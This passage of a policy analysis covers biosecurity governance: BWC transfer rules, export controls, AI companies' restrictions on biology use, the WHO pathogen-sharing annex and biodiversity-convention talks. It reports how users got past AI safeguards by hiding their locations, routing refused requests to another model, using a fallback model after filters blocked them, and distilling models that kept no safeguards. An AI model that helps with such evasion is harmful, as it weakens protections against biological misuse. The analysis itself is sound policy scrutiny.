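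Much of the text is limited to requests that governments "consider" or "explore" a measure, which probably made agreement possible. It does not specify who would pay for the testing teams, and the endorsing institutions cannot commit their governments. It would also be unwise for every country to build a full testing team, because two hundred small teams would compete for the same few specialists and make it harder to keep dangerous details secret.

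A country that mostly uses AI rather than develops it could start small, by naming a contact point and training a few biosafety officers, which it can do without anyone's permission. It can also test open models and biological design tools, which it can download and run itself, whereas testing an unreleased Claude or GPT model requires an agreement with the developer. The companies and the American and British institutes have done the least work on open tools, so even a small team in Nairobi or Jakarta could find something they had missed.

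## Who may use the models, tools and materials

States were arguing about access to biological equipment and samples long before AI. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) requires its parties to withhold help from weapons programmes and also to share what is needed for peaceful science, although the same equipment, such as a fermenter, can be used for both. AI has added chips, data and models to the dispute, and private companies now make some of the decisions about access.

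### What Articles III and X require

Article III of the BWC forbids parties to transfer banned agents, weapons or equipment "to any recipient whatsoever", or to help any state or organisation acquire them. In Article X, the parties agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and to carry out the convention without hampering each other's economic or technological development.

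The two articles conflict only when the purpose is in doubt. This happens often, and the exporting state then has to decide on incomplete evidence.

Review Conferences have tried to limit this discretion. The parties reiterate in a committee text from the 2011 conference, published by the United Nations, that they should not use Article III "to impose restrictions and/or limitations on transfers" for purposes consistent with the convention. An importer can cite this when an exporter refuses a sale, but the exporter can reply that it doubted the importer's purpose.

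### How the Australia Group works

Australia convened the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with ingredients and equipment bought from Western companies. The group later added biological items to its export controls. Members now include the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Mexico, Argentina and most of Europe. Non-members include China, Russia, Brazil, Iran, Pakistan and all African states.

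The members agree on common lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment, and each then requires a licence for exports of those items under its own law. A member that refuses a licence tells the others. If the same buyer then seeks essentially the same item from another member, that member is expected to consult the member that refused before approving the sale. Members also control unlisted items when an exporter knows or suspects that they are for a weapons programme.

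Suppose a vaccine institute in a non-member country orders a large fermenter from a German company, and Germany blocks the sale because it has doubts about a related laboratory. The institute then tries a Japanese supplier, and Japan consults Germany. One government's doubts can cut the institute off from much of the market, and the institute may never hear about them.

Many developing countries call this discriminatory. They have already renounced biological weapons by joining the BWC, yet they face further tests set by a group in which they have no vote, and they cannot appeal. Some have long wanted the BWC's parties to agree on export rules and a way to challenge refusals.

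Exporting states answer that Article III binds each of them, so they can't hand the decision to a committee that includes the buyer. They also say that they refuse few licences, that explaining a refusal could expose intelligence sources, and that companies sell more readily when a government has checked the customer. The legal argument is fairly strong as long as the BWC has no verification. The claim about refusals is harder to assess, because the members keep the details confidential.

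India criticised the Australia Group for years and then joined in 2018, partly to strengthen its case for entering the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a similar body for nuclear trade. To qualify, it had to adopt control lists that others had written. This looks like what Lloyd Gruber described, in which a state joins because staying outside has become the worse option, although India also gained a say in future lists.

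### The 2026 talks on "unilateral coercive measures"

"Unilateral coercive measures" is a UN term for sanctions and trade restrictions that states impose without Security Council authority. BWC discussions of these measures also cover refused export licences. CBW Events considers this probably the hardest issue before the Working Group.

On 18 August 2026 the chair, Frederico Meyer, asked India to consult other delegations on it. India had draft wording by that evening, and Norway became co-facilitator. Both countries belong to the Australia Group, but India has also long argued the importers' case, which made it a natural go-between. Meyer separately asked Australia, Cuba and the Netherlands to look for wording on transfer controls. After a day of private talks, the India–Norway group reported "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone".

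India's proposal on the Advisory Group of the planned cooperation mechanism took much of its language from earlier Review Conferences and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so that delegates would see wording their governments had already accepted. They still disagreed about whether to name Article X, how much work voluntary reports would create, and whether to protect trade for "peaceful uses" or for "purposes not prohibited under the Convention". The second phrase is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention and arguably makes it harder to refuse a military laboratory that works on protection against disease.

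On the last day, delegates rewrote a paragraph about "restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers to recall what earlier Review Conferences had said, then provisionally agreed on it. The phrase matches the 2011 text, so the paragraph probably repeats that understanding or a later version of it. Delegates accepted one of the paragraph's two sub-paragraphs and left the other for the December session. Recalling earlier language preserves the importers' principle but gives them no new way to contest a refusal.

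### New controls on chips, biotechnology and data

Most of the newer restrictions come from the United States and China, each acting alone. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 it added licence requirements for some laboratory instruments, partly because the biological data they produce could train AI models. A Justice Department rule then limited transfers of large sets of Americans' genetic and health data to six countries, including China and Russia.

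In October 2026 the United States and China both proposed further restrictions on biotechnology transactions. Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Treasury Department And China’s MOFCOM Propose Restrictions On Biotechnology Transactions* (2026) explains that the Treasury's proposal would bar American investors from buying stakes in, or forming joint ventures with, companies that do certain biotechnology work in China and other listed countries. Ordinary licensing deals would remain legal. The proposal defines the covered work broadly enough to include conventional drug development, and the Treasury has asked whether to limit the definition to advanced biotechnology.

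China has proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI and five in biopharmaceuticals, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). The proposal would ban the export of technology for specified genetic modification of pathogens and some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. It would also treat the weights of some AI models differently from the services built on them.

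| Measure | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | Sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries | In force since 2022, with repeated changes to the terms |
| US laboratory equipment controls | Exports of some instruments that produce detailed data on cells and proteins | Issued in January 2025 |
| US bulk data rule | Transfers of Americans' genetic and health data to six countries | In force since April 2025 |
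| US investment rule for biotechnology | Stakes and joint ventures in China and other listed countries | Proposed on 22 October; comments due 7 December |
| China's export catalogue | 40 technologies, of which 14 would be banned and 26 would need a licence | Proposed on 16 October; exporters must already register |

Preventing biological weapons is seldom the main purpose of these measures. The data rule is mostly about privacy and espionage, and the investment rule is also about competition in the drug industry. China's ban on pathogen technology is the closest to Article III. It also complicates China's diplomatic position, because China sponsored a 2021 General Assembly resolution that criticised undue restrictions on exports for peaceful purposes. A laboratory in a third country could now need permission from both leading states for different parts of the same project.

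### Who gets access to frontier models

AI companies restrict access by country and by type of work. Anthropic does not serve China, Russia or certain other countries, and since September 2025 it has also excluded firms majority-owned by entities in those countries. OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its models in 2024.

Even in the countries Anthropic serves, biologists have limited access to its models. The company released Fable 5 in June 2026 with nearly all biology blocked, so that people in other fields could have the model sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that, even after the August update, requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design go to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

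Trusted access is meant to solve this problem. A company checks who a researcher is and what the work is for, then relaxes its filters for that person. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes the company's work with the US government on such a scheme for its most capable models. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals more permissive versions of several models. Researchers who apply for free credits under a separate programme undergo a biosecurity assessment, and Anthropic treats its decisions as final.

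Under these schemes, a company acts rather like an export licensing office, but without a statute that sets out the grounds for refusal or a court to hear appeals. Governments can also override the company. According to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*, the Trump administration banned exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks over cybersecurity concerns. When it lifted the ban, Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American organisations.

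Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a restricted model for finding software flaws, suggests who might be admitted first to a similar programme in biology. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries added when the project expanded. Most of these are rich American allies. A biology programme that followed the same pattern would reach the laboratories that already have the most alternatives.

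### Anthropic's report on possible weapons research

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the company's models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believes no other company had published evidence of this kind from its own platform. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

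| Subject | What the user wanted | Link to a state | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A grant application for work that would make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Civilian researchers, with the work planned at a military institute | Filters blocked the application; Claude later helped to edit research documents |
| Bird flu | Study planning, data analysis and writing about how the virus adapts to mammals | A credible research institution outside the US | Weaker models gave mostly clerical help |
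| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox | A grant application on how these viruses evade the immune system | A state-associated disease laboratory | Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| Venoms | A catalogue of venom components and a system to design new ones | A state-supported programme | Filters allowed most of the work |
| Toxins | Redesign of several toxins, and progress reports | A national research programme | Filters allowed most of the work |

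Anthropic is confident that the work took place and that the users hid their locations, but it is much less sure what the work was for. It concludes that institutions linked to "state actors of concern" do a good deal of research with both peaceful and military uses, and that they want American models for it. The company does not assert that anyone intended harm or treat the cases as evidence that Claude is helping to create an imminent threat.

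All five projects have plausible defensive or medical purposes. Knowing which changes let bird flu spread among mammals helps health agencies recognise a dangerous strain early. The poxvirus proposal explicitly aimed to weaken the virus, and the venom project aimed to find painkillers and antidepressants. But the same venom catalogue also contained starting points for paralysing compounds, some derived from toxins on the Australia Group's list.

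The most suspicious detail comes from the toxin project, where the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. The programme may have had something to hide from outsiders, but scientists also withhold details to protect unpublished results or follow ordinary secrecy rules.

Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, notes that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate, but its headline is stronger than the evidence. The filters fully stopped only the chikungunya application. In the other cases, Anthropic closed accounts after the models had helped, and the operators of the platform behind the chikungunya request returned within days.

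The story became more exaggerated when it reached the BWC. *Постпред Бразилии предупредил об угрозе создания биологического оружия* (2026), from the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ, quotes Meyer telling a seminar on the convention that Anthropic had identified and prevented several attempts to create biological weapons. Anthropic had made no such claim. Translation may explain some of the difference, but within two weeks a company's tentative findings had become a reason for action in a treaty forum. The BWC has no scientific body that could have examined them first.

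### A company as judge of foreign laboratories

Anthropic can see things a government can't easily see, such as a draft grant application or a researcher's request to obscure a toxin's name. Drew Endy of Stanford thinks today's chatbots add relatively little to biological risk, but he welcomed Anthropic's monitoring. According to Enikos's account of a New York Times analysis, he says the company appears to be acting responsibly if its description is accurate.

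Some of the signs that made Anthropic suspicious are weak on their own. The users concealed their location, but anyone in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to do that to use Claude. A chemist designing fertiliser there would show much the same signs. Military involvement is also ambiguous, because armed forces have good reasons to study diseases that affect soldiers. The US Army, for example, developed an experimental chikungunya vaccine in the 1980s.

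The sample is one-sided too. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It published no matching search of American or allied military laboratories, so nobody can tell whether the dual-use work it found is unusual or is what virologists in many countries do. In its August post on safeguards, Anthropic also cited the US intelligence community's assessment of foreign weapons programmes, so its view of who is dangerous is not independent of its government's.

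Keeping the names secret protects scientists who may have done nothing wrong, but it also prevents the laboratories from responding and other states from checking the evidence. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic didn't say which "government authorities" it shared findings with. If the United States were among them, it could ask the other state for an explanation under Article V of the BWC, but it would probably be reluctant to reveal a company's private records to support its request.

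A fairer arrangement would apply the same criteria to every country, including the United States. Reviewers from several countries could examine a sample of cases in confidence and publish whether they agreed with the company's decisions. This wouldn't satisfy a government that objects to any American firm reading its scientists' work, but its scientists could use a model from another country.

### Managed access to biological design tools

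Managed access means a developer lets only approved people use a tool, or keeps the tool on its own servers and monitors requests. Google DeepMind took a similar approach with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. It first offered the model only through a website and later gave the weights to academic researchers on request. Its reasons were largely commercial, but the same arrangement could serve biosecurity.

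The more detailed proposals mostly concern general-purpose models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for tiers of release, in which a developer opens a model further only after showing that the risks are manageable. If applied to design tools, this approach would leave the great majority free to download. Only tools that could, for instance, enhance a dangerous property of a human pathogen would require an application and a record of use.

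Managed access is easier to justify for a few new tools than to enforce across the field. Many of the most worrying tools are already open, and a state laboratory that failed the vetting could train its own. A university group that releases a model at the end of a grant doesn't have the staff to check the credentials of applicants from 50 countries, so a shared service would have to vet them.

Developers can instead leave dangerous data out of the training set, as Brian Hie's team did with human viruses. This avoids the need to vet users. But vaccine researchers lose the capability too, and a skilled group can restore some of it by training the model further on the missing data.

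### How much time restriction buys

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, limit what these controls can achieve. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can remove such a model's safeguards cheaply and that licence terms are hard to enforce. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By May 2026 it estimated the gap at about four months.

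Suppose a step in a weapons project requires a model as good as today's best. A perfect ban on that model would delay the step by about four months, until an open model was good enough. That delay would matter little to a state programme planned to run for five years. It would be more useful to defenders if they knew what was coming, because they could use the time to update DNA screening software or test a safeguard.

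The estimate describes general ability, so the gap in biology could be wider or narrower. Developers of open models may leave biological data out of training, and a novice working alone may struggle to run a very large model without a hosting service that applies its own filters. China's proposed controls on model weights could also widen the gap if the final rule treats a public download as an export, since Chinese companies release many of the leading open models.

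A country excluded from Claude may eventually get some of Claude's abilities, without its filters, through models trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic says that seven Chinese laboratories have covertly trained their own models this way since February 2026, a practice known as illicit distillation. In Anthropic's own research, copied models gained dangerous capabilities even when the answers contained little biology, and they did not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in stopping this practice, but the risk it describes is plausible.

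The cases in the September report support a modest view of what restricting access can achieve. The scientists went to some trouble to reach American models, which suggests that they found them better than the models they could download. But the chikungunya researchers used a platform that sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse. Strict filters on one company's product therefore moved some work to where that company could no longer see it. If the same researchers ran an open model on their own computers, nobody outside would see the work.

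### What blanket restriction would cost

A blanket ban on advanced biological help would do the most harm to scientists who obey it. A public health laboratory in a poorer country might sequence samples during an mpox outbreak and want to know whether a mutation could weaken a vaccine. Because this is a virology question, Fable 5 would pass it to Opus 5. If Anthropic didn't serve the laboratory's country, the laboratory would get no answer unless it hid its location, as the scientists in the September report did.

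The four-month delay also matters much more here, because a weapons programme can wait for the next open model, but an outbreak may have peaked by then. Using an open model costs money, since a large one needs expensive chips or a paid hosting service, plus someone who can maintain it. A laboratory with one computer specialist may be better off with a filtered chatbot than with an unrestricted model it can't run.

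The current filters hinder researchers less than a complete ban would. When Fable 5's filters block a request, Opus 5 answers instead, and Opus 5 drafted the poxvirus grant application in an hour. A virologist who is refused Fable therefore still has a capable assistant, which also means that the filters protect less than they seem to.

Verifying each user and project would block less useful research than excluding whole countries but, depending on its design, could recreate the same inequality between countries. A reviewer in San Francisco will recognise an Oxford email address more easily than one from a provincial hospital in Indonesia. Companies could accept confirmation from a national biosafety officer or a regional public health agency, and give temporary access during a declared outbreak while they finish their checks. Some states would misuse the power to vouch for their own laboratories,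 so companies would still need to monitor the most dangerous kinds of work, whoever had vouched for the user.

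## Pathogen samples, genetic data and synthetic biology

Countries with little say over AI models or export controls have more bargaining power over biological material. Many new pathogens emerge in Africa, Asia and Latin America, which also hold much of the world's biodiversity. Drug companies and developers of biological design tools want samples and genetic sequences from these regions. Governments are negotiating the terms in the WHO and the Convention on Biological Diversity, and developing countries act in blocs in both.

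### What the Pandemic Agreement would exchange

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories. It had learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia did not expect to be able to afford. Four years later WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which manufacturers that want flu samples promise the WHO part of their future output or other help.

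The complaint resurfaced during Covid-19 because rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. When scientists in southern Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments responded with travel bans. A health minister could reasonably conclude that sharing data can hurt a country and doesn't help it get vaccines.

Pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) is a planned system that would extend the flu bargain to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the detailed PABS rules for an annex. Countries would share samples and sequences rapidly. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them, so that it wouldn't have to wait until richer buyers had their doses. They would donate at least 10% of production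 and reserve the rest for the WHO at affordable prices.

The 20% target covers only manufacturers that sign contracts with the WHO. If those companies made 60% of the world's supply, the WHO would receive 12% of the total. With world production at 500 million doses a month, that would be 60 million doses, compared with 100 million if every manufacturer took part. Participation therefore matters as much as the percentage, and companies have less reason to sign if they can get pathogen sequences without a contract.

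### What divides the negotiators

Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex for the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO members, in May 2026. They ended their last session that month without a deal, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), which reprints the WHO's statement. States can't sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until the annex is complete. The new deadline was May 2027, or earlier if members called a special session.

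Further rounds followed in July, September and November. In September, delegates agreed on the rough order of steps after a country detects a dangerous pathogen. The country would assess the risk and notify the WHO, and designated laboratories or databases would then make the samples and sequences available, each with a permanent identifier. But they did not agree that countries would have a legal duty to do any of this. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, gives the most detailed account of the September round. He writes for the Third World Network, a campaign group that usually sides with developing countries. The table combines his account with press reports of the July and November rounds.

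| Question | Many developing countries | Many developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Which pathogens PABS covers | A definite set, "comprised of" listed pathogens and new ones that meet set criteria | An open definition, "including" those pathogens |
| When to notify the WHO | After a national risk assessment | Within 24 hours of identifying the pathogen |
| When companies owe benefits | During outbreaks and international emergencies as well as pandemics | Mainly in a pandemic |
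| Who may use sequence data | Users who accept enforceable terms | Anyone, without giving a name |

The positions overlap more than the table suggests. A few developing countries also prefer "including", and countries from both groups want to start with a short list.

The European Union worries that a country could find a dangerous pathogen and not report it because nobody is ill yet. Other governments reply that a 24-hour reporting deadline would be unreasonable because some viruses their scientists find in remote animal populations pose no immediate danger to people. The EU's concern is legitimate, but a risk assessment with its own short deadline would address most of it.

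The disagreement about early benefits is harder to settle. Ramakrishnan quotes a delegate from a developing country who says his side cannot accept a duty to share while developed countries refuse access contracts and benefits in the early stages of an outbreak. This position is consistent, because an outbreak serious enough for other countries to need the virus is probably serious enough for the affected country to need vaccines.

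At the opening of the November round, Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group and for Egypt, Somalia and Sudan, said that access and benefit-sharing had to be on an equal footing. Pakistan and India said the same for their regions. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) also reports that Indonesia spoke for the Group for Equity, a cross-regional group. Some countries in these groups, above all India, have large drug industries, so the groups' position is hard to dismiss as a request for charity.

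The round ended on 13 November without a finished text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) again gives May 2027 as the target. The negotiators are well led for a late deal, because France's Anne-Claire Amprou, who co-chaired the final stage of talks on the main agreement, was due to join Brazil's Tovar da Silva Nunes as co-chair.

### How much leverage a virus gives

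The countries that hold new pathogens have less bargaining power than they would have had twenty years ago. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome appearing online, before it had a sample. A virus that spreads will also reach countries willing to share it. Some negotiators therefore argue that manufacturers will get the sequences whatever the annex requires.

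Pakistan rejected this argument in November, saying, "Availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access". Timing is the strongest part of its reply. A vaccine maker that gets a sequence three weeks late loses that time when infections may be doubling every few days. Even with the sequence, it needs samples to check its tests and vaccines against the real virus.

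A threat to withhold a virus is not very credible, because a country in the middle of an outbreak needs foreign help and would itself suffer from the delay. The blocs have more leverage in negotiations, where they can refuse to complete the annex. But refusing also delays the agreement, and the WHO has no claim to the 20% share until the agreement is in force.

### Sequence databases and the training of AI models

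Two kinds of sequence database already exist. GenBank, which the US government runs, and its European and Japanese partners let anyone download sequences anonymously. GISAID, founded after the Indonesian dispute, requires users to identify themselves and credit the scientists who supplied the data, and forbids them to pass the data on. In September the negotiators asked the WHO's staff for a paper on how the WHO might recognise databases for PABS.

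Developed countries favour anonymous access, according to *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, the Hindustan Times' account of the July round. The newspaper says this would make benefit-sharing impossible to implement, which slightly overstates the problem. The WHO could not prove that a manufacturer had used a particular sequence, but it could still ask large manufacturers to contribute whether or not they had.

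The choice between anonymous and registered access would also affect AI developers. A developer training a biological design tool may download millions of sequences at once, and under anonymous access nobody knows who has done so. If users had to register and sign a contract, the contract could specify whether training a model counts as use, whether the developer owes anything, and whether it may release the model's weights.

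Such a contract would be hard to enforce. A permanent identifier can track a sequence across databases, but it does not show how much the sequence contributed to a trained model. A drug company could also design a vaccine with an open model that someone else had trained on PABS data, without ever opening the database or signing anything. The contract would therefore have to pass obligations on to later users of the model. A flat contribution from large companies would be simpler than tracing each sequence.

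The Africa Group has proposed a "federated model", in which samples and data stay with countries or regions. A manufacturer would accept a data access agreement with the country or regional node that holds the data, then sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Countries that supply data would have much more control over it than if they deposited it in GenBank.

Under the federated model, a vaccine maker that needs one virus would have one more agreement to sign, which it could do in advance. An AI developer that wants data from 20 nodes might need 20 agreements, perhaps with different conditions on training. Standard terms would reduce the work. The nodes would also need good computer security, since data kept locally could still be stolen from a poorly protected server.

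The Pandemic Agreement leaves most biosecurity questions to other law. It requires PABS to operate consistently with existing rules on biosafety, biosecurity, export control and data protection. Countries can therefore still apply their own licensing rules to sample exports, and the 24-hour deadline under discussion would not settle what happens when a licence takes longer.

### How AI entered the biodiversity convention's work

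The parties to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to conserve nature, use it sustainably and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. They discuss synthetic biology, the design or redesign of organisms and their parts, mainly because an engineered organism could harm an ecosystem or replace a crop that people depend on. The convention does not cover biological weapons, but the tools used to design such organisms can also be used to develop weapons.

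The parties set up their first expert group on synthetic biology in 2014. Two years later, at a conference in Cancún, African and Caribbean states called for a moratorium, with support from El Salvador, Bolivia and Venezuela. IPS's *New Technologies in Debate in Biodiversity Conference* (2016) reports that Australia, Brazil and Canada led the opposition. Brazil is a developing country with enormous biodiversity, but it also has a large biotechnology and farming industry, so its genetic resources did not determine its position. The draft declaration avoided the word "moratorium" and invited countries to postpone some of the research.

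AI entered the biodiversity convention's work through a procedure for spotting new technology. According to Third World Network, the parties agreed in 2018 on the need for "broad and regular horizon scanning", and in 2022 they created a process and a new expert group to do it. The group assessed five topics, including the integration of AI and machine learning into synthetic biology. The convention therefore had an official group studying AI-assisted biology while the BWC's parties were still negotiating how to create one. It helped that the convention's experts could study AI as one of several technical developments, without a separate political decision on how to regulate it.

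At a 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked for a plan to help countries with training, technology and knowledge-sharing. The convention's secretariat says the plan should help countries assess and apply synthetic biology. The parties also created another expert group to examine the field's benefits and risks, and the group met in Montreal in May 2026.

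### The disagreements in Nairobi

The convention's scientific advisory body discussed the plan and the future of the expert group in Nairobi from 27 July to 1 August 2026. Most countries thought the draft plan was a good start. Developing countries were particularly interested in it because a few rich countries and companies hold most of the advanced research and patents. Down To Earth (2026), an Indian environmental magazine, reports that they fear facing the technology's risks without sharing in its benefits.

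States disagreed on how to respond. The African Group wanted predictable funding and a large role for regional support centres. Pacific island states supported the plan but stressed precaution and the consent of affected communities. India and Ghana wanted a precautionary approach that would support national biosafety rules, while the United Arab Emirates emphasised that the plan was voluntary.

The sharpest dispute was over whether to set up another expert group, which might have continued the work on AI. Zimbabwe preferred to spend the available money on the plan. Panama and Argentina said a new group would duplicate work under one of the convention's protocols and at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries. Some delegates refused to discuss the group's tasks because they thought this would amount to accepting the group. Earth Negotiations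 Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026) calls the discussions "fraught".

Delegates who were willing to discuss the group disagreed about its size. Some wanted three experts from each region instead of four, or 15 members instead of 20 if the convention used its usual five regions. Tanzania, India, the United Arab Emirates, Ghana and Bahrain called for geographical balance. No state in Nairobi seems to have objected to this, whereas the American delegation did in the BWC talks.

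The meeting sent the following alternatives to the main conference, all still in brackets:

- a new expert group on AI and computational biology, or on their convergence with synthetic biology
- a new group on conservation uses, or on methods for assessing the good and bad effects of synthetic biology
- no new group for now

In one bracketed sentence, the parties considered acknowledging that the convention lacked a clear way to identify the latest technical developments and assess their effects on biodiversity, even though they had agreed eight years earlier that horizon scanning was needed. This suggests that they found it easier to commission studies than to decide who should keep doing them.

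The recorded objections to more expert work came from developing countries, not from the states that lead in AI. Their argument about money is reasonable, since a poor country gains more from trained regulators than from another report. But without an expert group, they would depend on assessments by the OECD, companies or the leading states, and most of them have no vote on any of those. Argentina may also have objected because it exports genetically modified crops and could lose from stricter rules.

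### What the parties decided in Yerevan

The convention's 17th conference of the parties, COP17, ended in Yerevan, Armenia, on 31 October 2026. The parties adopted about 50 items, including a decision on synthetic biology. Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* does not describe the decision's terms, including whether the parties created the new expert group or kept the wording on AI. Because the parties decide by consensus, any of the states that had opposed the group in Nairobi could have blocked its creation.

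The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity set up the Cali Fund to share the benefits of genetic sequence data. They ask large companies that use such data to pay 1% of their profit or 0.1% of their revenue. The founding decision lists AI services related to sequence data among the sectors expected to contribute, so a company that sells access to a biological design tool could be asked to pay. This links AI to benefit-sharing more directly than the Pandemic Agreement's 20% target, which applies only to health products.

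Payment into the fund is voluntary. The fund aims to raise at least $1 billion a year, but Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity* quotes the conservation group WWF as saying that companies had pledged only $10,000 by the end of COP17. If companies paid 0.1% of their revenue, meeting the target would require contributions from companies with combined annual sales of at least $1 trillion, more than half of what the world spends on medicines each year.

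Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17* reports that the conference confirmed the recommended rates but left several rules for the next conference in 2028. Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet told AFP that the delay would practically ensure that the fund stayed empty until then, according to Le360's *En Arménie, clôture d’une COP 17 «pas à la hauteur des enjeux»*. She is probably right, because a company that pays now gives up money that its competitors keep. Down To Earth's *Nairobi meetings 2026* reports that developing countries had already complained in August about a lack of transparency in benefit-sharing from sequence data.

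The fund's experience also explains why the Africa Group wants contracts under PABS. The biodiversity convention left sequence data open and asked companies to pay after using it, but almost none did.

### What American absence changes

President Trump began the US withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025 and ended American participation in the pandemic talks. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States signed the biodiversity convention in 1993, but the Senate never approved it, so American officials can attend its meetings only as observers.

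The absence of the United States removes one possible veto. In May 2025 the remaining members adopted a Pandemic Agreement with a production target for drug companies, which it is hard to imagine the Trump administration accepting. In the preceding committee vote, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained.

But the other countries still could not set whatever rules they wanted. The annex stalled after the United States had left, because European and other governments with large drug industries share many of its commercial interests. In the biodiversity convention, where the United States has no vote, Australia, Brazil and Canada resisted a moratorium on synthetic biology. In the bargaining model used earlier, removing a state widens the range of possible agreements only if no remaining state has a similar limit.

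Because the United States is not a party to either treaty, neither could oblige it to regulate American design tools such as Evo 2 or to put conditions on GenBank. If a European laboratory placed a PABS sequence in GenBank, an American developer could train a model on it without owing anything to the country that supplied the sequence.

The effect on American companies is less clear. PABS would work through contracts between manufacturers and the WHO, so an American company could still sign one, perhaps to get early samples, even though its government had left the WHO. In an emergency, however, the US government could order the company to supply Americans first, as it did with some vaccine materials during the Covid-19 pandemic. Payments to the Cali Fund are voluntary even for companies in member countries, so American non-membership matters less there than it would if payment were compulsory.

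The United States can also seek samples without a multilateral agreement. Since late 2025 it has negotiated bilateral health agreements with African governments, starting with Kenya, and has asked partners to share pathogen samples and data. A country that depends on American money for HIV treatment may find it hard to refuse. Each agreement gives American companies another source of samples and less reason to sign a WHO contract. This resembles Gruber's go-it-alone power, because states that would rather bargain as a bloc may sign separately once their neighbours do.

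China belongs to both forums, so it gains some of the influence that the United States would otherwise have. Its participation is also especially useful to anyone who wants the rules to cover a leading AI state. If China ratified an annex, the annex would cover a large drug industry and many developers of biological AI models, though not American developers.

### Open data, fair shares and security

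Scientists have good reasons to want open sequence data. During an outbreak, a laboratory can design a test within days of seeing a genome, and others can check the work. Small research groups benefit most from data they can download without legal help. Public sequences also made it possible to train the open models that universities in poorer countries adapt.

Benefit-sharing and security both require some knowledge of who uses the data, but they involve different decisions about access. Under PABS, a company that accepts the terms should get access, while a security reviewer might refuse a user who is willing to sign and pay. If negotiators wrote one set of rules for both purposes, a government could cite security to reject a foreign laboratory for commercial reasons, as importers suspect exporters of doing under the Australia Group.

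Security limits could also work against the countries that supply the data. Suppose a laboratory in Uganda sequences a new virus and an American company trains a model on the result. If the company then restricts the model because its capabilities with human viruses pose a security risk, the Ugandan scientists may have to apply for access to a tool they helped to make. PABS could prevent this by requiring developers to offer vetted scientists in the supplying countries the same access as anyone else. This would cost companies little and would give developing countries a benefit before a pandemic, when they say they receive too little.

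Most sequence data do not need security restrictions. A virus's genome is needed to make tests and vaccines, and on its own it reveals fairly little about how to make the virus more dangerous. Experimental results that link particular genetic changes to easier spread or escape from immunity are more sensitive, because a model trained on them could learn to predict such changes. In early 2026, researchers from Johns Hopkins and other universities proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data by risk and restrict only a small part of it. This would leave ordinary outbreak data open, or open to registered users if PABS requires registration.

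The leading states could assign the levels alone, as the American standards agency NIST will do with its list of sequences for DNA screening. Alternatively, an advisory group under PABS could assign them, since negotiators are already discussing such a group and how it should report. A group with members from the countries that supply pathogens would be better placed to notice when a restriction would slow ordinary disease control. It would still need the cooperation of the large databases, because restricting a file in a WHO-recognised database would achieve nothing if GenBank offered the same file to anonymous users.

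## How India, African states and South-East Asian states seek a say

In the WHO talks, small African delegations can let one country speak for the whole African group. The BWC talks are harder for small delegations to follow because drafting groups meet in parallel. On 19 August 2026, five groups were active, so a state with one delegate could attend only one and had to learn about the other four from short reports to the plenary. According to CBW Events, a number of delegations were in this position most of the time.

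### Who pays for delegates to attend

Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the European Union sponsored 33 experts from developing countries to attend the August session. CBW Events records no objection to the EU's sponsorship, although the United States that same week opposed letting donors outside the convention pay into the cooperation fund.

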